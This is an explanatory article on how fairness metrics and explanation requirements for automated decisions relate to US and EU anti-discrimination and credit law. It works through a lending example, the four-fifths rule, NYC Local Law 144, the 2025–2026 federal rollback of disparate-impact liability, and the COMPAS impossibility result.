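# Fairness metrics and explainability as legal requirements for AI: where they conflict and what the research shows

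## Two things the law asks of automated decisions

Banks, employers, landlords, hospitals and welfare agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, an apartment or a benefit. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union regulate these decisions in two main ways. They prohibit discrimination, which in many settings includes discrimination that people can detect only by comparing results across groups. They also give individuals a right to learn why a decision went against them.

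Computer scientists have built tools for both demands. A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats two groups, such as the ratio of their approval rates. To give reasons for a decision, a developer can either build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, or use a separate method that produces an explanation of the output afterwards. The American legislators who first put the two demands into one statute expected them to support each other, and sometimes they do. But a lender or an employer that tries to meet every requirement at once can find that some of them conflict, for reasons that vary considerably from case to case.

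### From an application to a decision

A predictive model takes facts about a person, called inputs, and estimates something that nobody knows yet. For a loan, the inputs might be income, existing debts and years in the current job, and the model estimates whether the applicant would repay. The estimate is a score, and the lender picks a threshold and approves everyone whose score reaches it. Choosing the threshold is a business decision, separate from the statistics. A lower threshold lets in more people who will repay and also more who won't.

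Lenders scored applicants long before machine learning. The US Senate's banking committee described the practice in a January 1976 report, preserved in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976). A typical system gave points for eight to twelve characteristics of the applicant, based on how earlier customers with similar characteristics had behaved. The committee reported that at one large retailer in the spring of 1974, 10.23 percent of the money owed by customers who had scored 180 to 189 points was two to eight months overdue, compared with 2.02 percent for those who had scored 330 or above. The scores separated customers into groups with very different levels of risk, but could not identify which customers within a group would fall behind. Some senators on the committee objected to this because it judged each applicant by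 the statistical record of other people. The majority thought a carefully built system was fairer than a loan officer's impressions.

Today a computer usually derives the scoring rule from past cases. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, set out the standard procedure. A developer collects *n* past cases, each with inputs *x* and a known outcome *y*, settles on a family of possible rules *H*, and has the computer search that family for the rule *h* with the smallest average error:

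$$\min_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the actual outcome. The formula doesn't refer to groups, so a rule that predicts well for a large group and badly for a small one can still have a low average error.

The formula also treats the recorded outcome as the true one, though it may be only a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. Kirat and colleagues give the example of pretrial detention, where developers want to predict crime but can train a model only on arrests, which differ strongly by neighborhood and race. Lenders' records have a different gap, because lenders see whether the people they approved repaid but never learn whether the people they refused would have.

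A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race, sex, religion or age, that the law bars as a ground for the decision. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome the model predicts. If 80 of every 100 applicants in a group would repay, its base rate for repayment is 80 percent. Base rates can differ between groups for many reasons, including past discrimination in jobs and housing, and a base rate alone doesn't show which reason applies.

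### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A, 800 of whom would repay, and 1,000 from group B, 600 of whom would repay. The lender uses the same model for both groups, and in each group the model approves 90 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
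| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 720 | 540 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 80 | 60 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 60 | 120 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 140 | 280 |

"Positive" here means that the model predicts repayment and the lender approves the loan. A true positive is an approved applicant who repays, and a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults. In criminal justice, a positive prediction usually means that the person will reoffend, so the same terms can describe good or bad news. The table also shows how the refused applicants would have behaved, which no real lender knows.

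Someone checking for discrimination would compare the two columns, but the answer depends on which rows they divide by which. People who agree on every count in the table can therefore disagree about whether the lender has treated the groups equally.

The table doesn't help the 60 people in group B who were refused but would have repaid. Each of them would want to know what in their application counted against them, whether the lender had its facts right, and perhaps what they could change before applying again. These answers wouldn't help someone checking for discrimination. Even if the lender sent accurate reasons to all 340 refused applicants in group B, no single letter would show how group B had fared compared with group A.

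### Why legislators wanted both

American concern with results across groups grew out of employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination by employers. In 1971 the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that the prohibition covered neutral-looking job requirements that disproportionately excluded Black workers and had not been shown to relate to the work. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a neutral practice burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. According to Kirat and colleagues, British politicians learned of the idea on a visit to the United States and wrote it into the Sex Discrimination Act of 1975 and the Race Relations Act of 1976.

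Next, the U.S. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1974) prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and entitled every rejected applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. The ban on discrimination and the right to reasons are in the same section of the statute, under the heading "Prohibited discrimination; reasons for adverse action."

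The text of that section contains no test for group results, but the committees discussed them in their reports, which the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file reproduces. The Senate committee wrote that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and it named *Griggs* as a guide. The House committee had taken a similar position in 1975, but it said that a mismatch between a lender's borrowers and the local population would not by itself break the law. Such statistics could still be used to open a case.

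The Senate committee had several purposes for requiring lenders to give reasons. A lender who expects to explain a decision, it wrote, is "much less likely to rest it on improper grounds." Rejected applicants would learn why they fell short, for instance because they had recently changed jobs or already owed too much, and could correct any wrong or incomplete information the lender had relied on. The committee based its claim about deterrence on an argument about incentives, but it had some experience to support the point about corrections. Lenders that volunteered their reasons had found that applicants supplied missing facts and sometimes turned out to be good customers.

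The right to reasons nearly failed to become law. Representative Leonor Sullivan complained that rejected consumers went to the credit bureau and found nothing adverse in their files. She proposed the right in the House committee and lost on an 18–18 tie. The Senate revived it in a version that called for a "concise indication" of the applicant's deficiencies. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced this with "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken," which lenders with complicated models now have to provide.

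*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), a set of case studies on how policymakers use these ideas, sorts the purposes of the credit rule into educating consumers and discouraging discrimination. Congress thus meant the reasons partly to discourage discrimination, but the case studies record disagreement about whether they do. An officer at one lender said that the duty makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world what their model relies on. Other analysts found that consumers can seldom act on the notices.

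In Europe the two demands developed mostly in separate bodies of law. France's data protection act of January 1978 gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing when someone used its results against them. It also restricted decisions based solely on an automated profile. The European Community adopted both ideas in its 1995 Data Protection Directive, and the EU kept them in the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. The worry behind these provisions was that automated systems would be used to judge people who had no way to respond, which can happen to anyone, whatever group they belong to.

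Group results fall mainly under European equality law. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination regulations*, points to the race and employment directives of 2000, which cover both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, the nearest EU counterpart to disparate impact. He describes how the traditions later mixed in the EU's AI Act of 2024. The European Commission drafted the Act as product safety regulation without explicit individual rights, and legislators added provisions on discrimination as the bill progressed.

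American credit law has recently moved the other way, separating two requirements that Congress had joined. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed federal credit rules, removed the "effects test" from them. It also declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the notice at the head of the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The deleted wording dated from 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives July 21 as the date the change took effect. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

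The duty to give specific reasons remains because Congress wrote it into the statute. The future of the effects test is less certain. Two organizations, whose lawyers include the National Consumer Law Center, sued the CFPB over the rule on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A court may read the 1976 history differently from the agency.

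### Three ways requirements can conflict

People often call any difficulty in meeting two requirements a "trade-off," and the word covers at least three situations that need different responses.

Meding notes that certain fairness metrics are mathematically incompatible, so no model can satisfy them together except in special cases. More data or better engineering doesn't resolve the conflict, so someone has to choose which metric to satisfy. If the law leaves that choice open, the party under scrutiny may make it. Meding warns of "fairness hacking," in which a developer picks whichever metric makes the system look fair.

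Other requirements trade off in practice, and how much of one a developer must give up to get more of another depends on the data and the model. Kirat and colleagues reproduce an artificial example with a majority and a minority group. A model trained to minimize average error classified 97 percent of the majority correctly and 58 percent of the minority. When the developers trained it to minimize the error of whichever group fared worst, the figures became 83 and 82 percent. These results come from one dataset and one family of models, and with more data on the minority, the same gain might have required a much smaller loss for the majority. *Five policy uses* suggests that the credit rules on giving reasons may push lenders toward simpler models that they can explain, but the accuracy lost by switching also has to be measured in each case, and it could be zero.

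In the remaining situation, one law forbids what a company would have to do to comply with another. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes this claim in a lawsuit over New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, which covers home lending. The state adopted the rule in December 2025, and the association asked a federal court to strike it down in September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the argument. According to the association, a challenger can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants and need not show that the gap is large. The lender then has to prove that there was no less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the same business need with a smaller disparity. The association argues that lenders can best protect themselves by considering race when they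 lend, which federal law prohibits.

No judge had ruled on the case when Romero wrote. Much depends on the word "surest." A lender can often narrow a gap without looking at any applicant's race by changing a neutral criterion for everyone, such as lowering a minimum income. The lender can obey both laws if changes like that are enough, but the association's complaint has more force if they aren't, or if they cost too much in defaults. So the legal conflict depends partly on a practical trade-off, which can be settled only with the lender's data.

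Legal conflicts also differ from mathematical ones because officials can create or remove them. In 1976 Congress allowed lenders to run special credit programs for people with particular social needs, and to turn away applicants who did not qualify for them. The CFPB's April 2026 rule bars lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex as the shared characteristic of participants in such a program. A lender that had been narrowing a gap between groups this way lost that option, even though its model, its applicants and their base rates had not changed.

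## Fairness metrics and the discrimination tests they resemble

The lender in the example approved 78 percent of group A's applicants and 66 percent of group B's, but it approved the same share of good borrowers in both groups. Each fairness metric is based on one such comparison. Courts also compare groups, but they consider other factors that no metric includes.

In the formulas below, *G* is the applicant's group, *Y* is the true outcome (1 for someone who would repay, 0 for someone who would default) and *Ŷ* is the lender's decision (1 for approval). *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = a) is the share of group A that the lender approves. The part after the bar shows which applicants the share is calculated from.

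### Comparing groups

Demographic parity requires the lender to select both groups at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$$

The lender's approval rates of 78% and 66% differ by 12 percentage points, with a ratio of 0.846, so it doesn't meet demographic parity, which requires equal rates. Demographic parity doesn't consider whether applicants actually repay. A lender could therefore satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in group A and approving the same share of group B at random.

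Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, which compares people who have the same true outcome:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

The lender satisfies this exactly, because in both groups it approves 90 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. A real lender can only estimate whether it meets either standard, because it doesn't know *Y* for the applicants it refused. If the recorded outcomes are skewed, as arrest records can be, groups with the same measured error rates can still have different true error rates.

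Predictive parity looks only at the people the lender selected:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=b)$$

In group A, 720 of the 780 approved applicants repay, or 92.3 percent. In group B, 540 of 660 do, or 81.8 percent. Group A's higher repayment rate does not imply that the lender holds that group to a stricter standard.

To see why, consider calibration within groups, which applies to the score *S* that the model produces before the lender sets a threshold:

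$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=b) \quad \text{for every score } s$$

The lender's table contains no scores, so it can't show whether the model is calibrated. Suppose that at another lender every approved applicant has a score of either 0.95 or 0.75, and that in both groups 95 percent of those with the higher score repay, as do 75 percent of those with the lower score. If 80 of every 100 approved applicants in group A have the higher score, but only 30 of every 100 in group B, then 91 percent of group A's borrowers repay and 81 percent of group B's. The model is calibrated and everyone faced the same threshold, yet predictive parity fails because a larger share of group A's borrowers had the higher score. When base rates differ, no realistic model satisfies all of these group metrics at once.

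### Comparing individuals

A model can satisfy a group metric on average and still treat a particular applicant arbitrarily. Dwork and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness, which limits how differently a model may treat two similar people *x* and *x′*:

$$D\big(M(x), M(x')\big) \le d(x, x')$$

*M*(*x*) is the applicant's chance of approval, *D* is the gap between two applicants' chances, and *d* measures how different the two applicants are for the decision being made. If *d* is 0.05, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. An ordinary threshold violates this limit, because two almost identical applicants on either side of it have chances of 0 and 1. Dwork and colleagues therefore allowed decisions to be partly random.

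Choosing *d* is the difficult part. Someone has to decide whether an applicant who spent two years caring for a parent is similar to one who worked throughout, and most of the moral disagreement is about that decision.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to the other group:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow a}=1 \mid X=x, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow b}=1 \mid X=x, G=a)$$

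Here *X* stands for the applicant's actual inputs. The arrow means that the analyst changes the applicant's group in a causal model, along with everything that depends on it. If group membership affected where the applicant grew up, and that affected their income, the imagined applicant also has a different income. A model that never receives the group as an input can therefore still fail this test.

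Data alone seldom settle which causal model is right. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) raises the deeper objection that race is not a trait one can switch separately from the rest of a person's social position.

### The American test

US courts decide disparate-impact cases in three steps, which Banking Exchange's *Why bankers fear the effects test* sets out for lenders. The court asks whether a neutral-looking policy has a discriminatory effect, whether the policy serves a business necessity, and whether that necessity could be met with less harm. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, two decades after *Griggs* (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026).

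The burden of proof moves between the parties. A worker has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does, the worker can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. HUD (2013), the federal housing department, adopted a burden-shifting test for housing.

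Demographic parity resembles only the opening step. Federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule for that step since they issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines cover employment, not lending, but the lender in the example would pass under the rule with a ratio of 0.846.

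The same gap looks worse by other measures. The lender refuses 34 percent of group B and 22 percent of group A, so group B's refusal rate is 1.55 times as high. Among 2,000 applicants, a 12-point gap is about six standard deviations from zero, the gap expected if the true approval rates were equal. Courts have often treated two or three standard deviations as significant.

Small samples create the opposite problem. If a lender approved eight of ten applicants in one group and six of ten in the other, the ratio would be 0.75, and the lender would fail because of a difference of two approvals. The guidelines let agencies act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, and disregard a larger one that rests on a few people.

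Courts must also decide whom to compare. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at Alaskan salmon canneries pointed out that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the companies' better jobs. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison because many cannery workers might not have been qualified for the better jobs. It wanted the racial makeup of those jobs compared with that of qualified people in the labor market. When a court counts only qualified people, its test is closer to equal opportunity than to demographic parity, and the lender in the example looks much better. But a court can observe only credentials, such as a license or a degree, and not who would do the job well.

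Predictive parity and calibration matter more when the employer or lender defends its practice, since they show whether a score means the same thing in both groups. Similarly, under the Uniform Guidelines, a test may be unfair when one group scores lower and the difference doesn't correspond to a difference in job performance. Still, an accurate score isn't enough to win, because another model might predict equally well with a smaller disparity. None of the metrics can show whether such an alternative exists, since each describes a single model.

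### The European test

The EU's 2000 race directive defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral practice that would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage" compared with others. An organization can defend such a practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The practice is not necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim. The employment directive uses much the same test for religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

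Europe has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. About 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought the gap did not look large enough on its face to suggest discrimination, but said a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. It left the final decision to the British courts.

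In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed its meters 6 to 7 m above the ground in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at normal height elsewhere. The case did not involve selection rates. The Court left open whether the practice was direct or indirect discrimination and held that a disadvantage need not be especially serious to count as discrimination.

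Direct discrimination is closer to the individual metrics. Meding explains that the race directive compares how one person is treated with how another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation." A judge must decide which situations are comparable, as a developer does when choosing the distance *d*. Unlike American disparate treatment, direct discrimination in European law does not require intent.

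Counterfactual fairness resembles the causal question in such cases. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability*, a June 2026 Justice Department opinion, argues that a lender who takes no account of a trait would have made the same decision had the trait been different. This hypothetical changes the trait and leaves the rest of the application alone. Counterfactual fairness also changes whatever the trait influenced, so a model that never sees race can pass the opinion's test but still be counterfactually unfair.

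| Metric | Lender's result (A, B) | Nearest legal question | What a court must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 78%, 66% | Does a neutral practice disadvantage one group? | A suitable comparison group, the justification, possible alternatives |
| Equalized odds | 90%, 90% (would repay); 30%, 30% (would default) | Do equally qualified people fare alike? | Whether the recorded outcome is a fair measure of qualification |
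| Predictive parity | 92.3%, 81.8% | Does the practice serve its purpose in both groups? | Whether the purpose is legitimate and the practice necessary |
| Calibration within groups | Requires scores | Does a score mean the same in both groups? | The same judgments about purpose and necessity |
| Individual fairness | Requires a distance *d* | Were two people in comparable situations? | Which differences between them matter |
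| Counterfactual fairness | Requires a causal model | Did the trait cause the decision? | Intent, in the United States but not in the EU |

Metrics can also measure disparities that the law may not recognize as discrimination. A developer can easily compute approval rates for women over fifty, for example, but Meding notes that it is still an open question whether the Court of Justice recognizes discrimination that appears only for a combination of two traits.

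### Can a metric stand in for a judge?

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue that developers cannot turn EU discrimination law into a threshold in code. Judges must decide who belongs to the disadvantaged group, whom to compare it with, how large a gap is too large and what evidence is enough. The Court of Justice has answered these questions differently from case to case, often relying on common sense where statistics were missing. Wachter and her colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength because what counts as equal treatment depends on the setting.

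But common sense works badly for automated decisions. A model may disadvantage people through a combination of inputs that nobody would associate with a protected group, and an applicant who never sees how others fared has no reason to suspect anything. The authors therefore want organizations to produce a standard statistic that judges can use as a starting point. They propose conditional demographic disparity. It is present when a group makes up a larger share of the refused applicants than of the approved ones, among people who are alike in some legitimate respect *R*:

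$$P(G=b \mid \hat{Y}=0, R=r) > P(G=b \mid \hat{Y}=1, R=r)$$

Before conditioning on income, group B makes up 60.7 percent of the example lender's refusals and 45.8 percent of its approvals. Suppose that 700 applicants in group A and 400 in group B have high incomes, and that in both groups the lender approves 90 percent of high earners and 50 percent of everyone else. These rates produce the 780 and 660 approvals in the table. Group B then makes up 36.4 percent of both the refused and the approved among high earners, and 66.7 percent of both among everyone else, so the disparity after conditioning on income is zero.

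The conclusion then depends on whether income belongs in *R*. If income is a sound measure of ability to repay, conditioning on it removes a misleading comparison. But if group B earns less because employers discriminated against its members, conditioning on income hides a disadvantage that the lender is passing on. EU law also requires the organization to justify its criteria, and a developer who puts income into *R* has treated it as justified before anyone has argued that it is. The statistic is useful evidence as long as the organization also reports the unconditional figures and explains its choice of *R*.

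Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, agree that law is not a decision procedure, but point out that the Court's own reasoning also rests on unstated moral assumptions. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that some biased models commit direct discrimination, which an organization generally cannot justify. For those models, a statistic designed to open a discussion of justification would be irrelevant.

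### What the AI Act leaves open

The EU AI Act names none of these metrics and, as Meding observes, doesn't define "bias." He borrows a definition from a 2021 European Commission document, which describes bias as systematic, repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination and take steps against them. An annex on technical documentation requires providers to record the metrics they used for "potentially discriminatory impacts," but lets them choose which metrics to use.

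Meding also finds that the Act regulates the data going into a system more than the results coming out. Results can be unequal even when the input data is good. The lender's table has 1,000 applicants from each group, but the approval rates still differ. Meding recommends more specific methods for auditing and testing.

Standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC has been drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. An earlier international report, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), describes demographic parity, equalized odds and other metrics without setting a threshold for any of them. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements the standard covers. The presumption doesn't extend to the equality directives, so a rejected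 applicant could still sue for indirect discrimination.

### New York City prescribes a ratio

New York City, by contrast, put a formula into its rules. Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion without a bias audit and the required notices. The law dates from 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish the results, according to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*.

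For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor computes the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Dividing each rate by the highest rate gives the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

The four-fifths rule uses this ratio. If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

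The median version can miss a disparity at the cutoff an employer uses. For example, suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, but their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews about the top 5 percent, it invites 6.1 percent of the higher-scoring group and 4.0 percent of the other, a ratio of 0.66.

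The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply. It also omits age and disability. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" because the audits cover one type of bias for a narrow set of protected groups. They also cover only the first step of the legal test for disparate impact, since the auditor doesn't have to examine whether the tool predicts job performance or whether a less discriminatory one exists.

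For that study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because city rules limit it to tools that outweigh every other criterion, overrule human judgment or form the sole basis for a decision, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is violating the law, has no such tool or has decided that its tool doesn't qualify. The study's term for this is "null compliance." Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been good, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish.

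In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and identified 17 potential violations, while the city had found one, according to the compliance vendor RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the audit also found inconsistent handling of complaints and little proactive enforcement, and that the city agreed to most of its recommendations. Employers and officials kept wide discretion over whether anyone measured a disparity, even though the law set a precise formula for measuring it.

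### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While New York was auditing its law, the federal government was abandoning disparate-impact liability, the doctrine behind that law. President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." It required agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review their pending cases and existing settlements. It also required the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose this liability. A president can't repeal a statute by order, so the changes since then have come through rules, legal opinions and decisions not to sue.

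Disparate impact doctrine allows defendants to justify a policy that produces unequal outcomes, and in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs who rely on a statistical gap to show that the defendant's policy caused it. In the order, the president describes disparate impact as a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That description would fit demographic parity enforced as a rule.

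The FTC argues in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* that the business-necessity defense often gives little protection, and that companies can reliably avoid claims only by balancing their results by race. It supports this mainly with judges' separate opinions and legal scholars' articles, which explain the incentive but don't measure how many companies respond to it. If companies do behave that way, the later steps of the test matter less than they appear to. The commission also lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies." The statement dates from August 7, 2026, and the commission will still bring disparate-treatment cases in lending, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*.

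In credit, the decisive change was the CFPB's April rule against the effects test. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and said most opposed it (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*), but adopted it as proposed. The new rule still covers a neutral criterion that a lender designs or applies as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group, but not a proxy that a lender's model picks up by accident.

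Whether the credit statute covers disparate impact depends on how one reads its wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its wording refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The employment statute prohibits practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the housing statute has a similar phrase. DOJ lawyers point out that the credit statute has no such phrase. It prohibits discriminating "on the basis of" a trait, which they read as requiring intent. In 2018 their office informally advised that the broader reading was reasonable. The office says it changed its view because courts now look for the best reading of a statute instead of accepting any reasonable one from an agency.

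The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) responds that Congress modeled the credit statute on *Griggs*, and that agencies and courts accepted the effects test for about fifty years. The legislative history favors the NCLC, since both congressional committees endorsed looking at effects, but the Justice Department has the stronger textual argument because the statute lacks the phrase the Supreme Court relied on. The Court has never decided whether the effects test applies to credit, and its recent emphasis on statutory text favors the government.

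The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the federal court in Washington before the rule took effect. It argues that the rule contradicts the statute, that the bureau allowed only 32 days for comments and ignored substantive ones, and that the acting director lacked authority to issue the rule. According to the NCLC, the alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds.

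Employment law has been harder to change because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate-impact rules were unconstitutional. The department's lawyers accept disparities as evidence only where those disparities strongly suggest intentional discrimination, according to a passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion doesn't amend the statute or end private and state claims.

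The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also planned to rescind its interpretive rules in the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. National Law Review adds that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. In July, EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers and unions disclose the makeup of their workforces. The CFPB had already removed prices and reasons for denial from the data that small-business lenders must report. Such changes affect every metric, because outsiders can't compare groups without data on each group.

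Disparate-impact claims are still possible under some federal and state laws. The Fair Housing Act still allows them for mortgages because the Supreme Court has ruled on that statute directly, although HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that a disparate impact may still be unlawful there, and Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. Mortgage lenders therefore still have reason to compare approval rates across groups anywhere in the country, while a credit card company's reason to do so depends largely on where its customers live.

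## Why the fairness criteria cannot all be met

The lender's error rates are the same in both groups, but its approval rates and predictive values differ. As long as the groups' base rates differ, the lender can't make all three equal across the groups, however good its model is. Researchers proved several versions of this result in 2016, after a public argument about a score that American courts used for criminal defendants.

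### The dispute over COMPAS

Northpointe's COMPAS tool rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black defendants low risk about half as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased.

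Northpointe defended COMPAS on the grounds of predictive parity, meaning that among the people it rated high risk, similar shares of each group reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp pointed to calibration, which COMPAS also satisfied. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalyzed the records of 6,150 defendants and found that COMPAS did meet both criteria.

Some critics objected that ProPublica counted everyone with a score above 4 as high risk, but the error rates remained unequal with a cutoff of 7. Criminal history explained only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

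### One equation links the rates

Chouldechova then showed that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of people with the outcome who receive a positive prediction, so the group has *N* × *p* × TPR true positives. The false positive rate, FPR, is the same share among people without the outcome, which gives *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR false positives. The predictive value, PPV, is the share of positive predictions that turn out to be correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Therefore:

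$$N(1-p)\,\text{FPR} = N p\,\text{TPR} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

Dividing both sides by *N*(1 − *p*) gives Chouldechova's relation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR), their false positive rates must differ. The only exception is a decision rule that never produces a false positive, because both rates are then zero. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any yes-or-no decision, whoever makes it.

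In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, *p*/(1 − *p*), was 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If a tool had equal predictive values for both groups and flagged the same share of reoffenders in each, its false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap.

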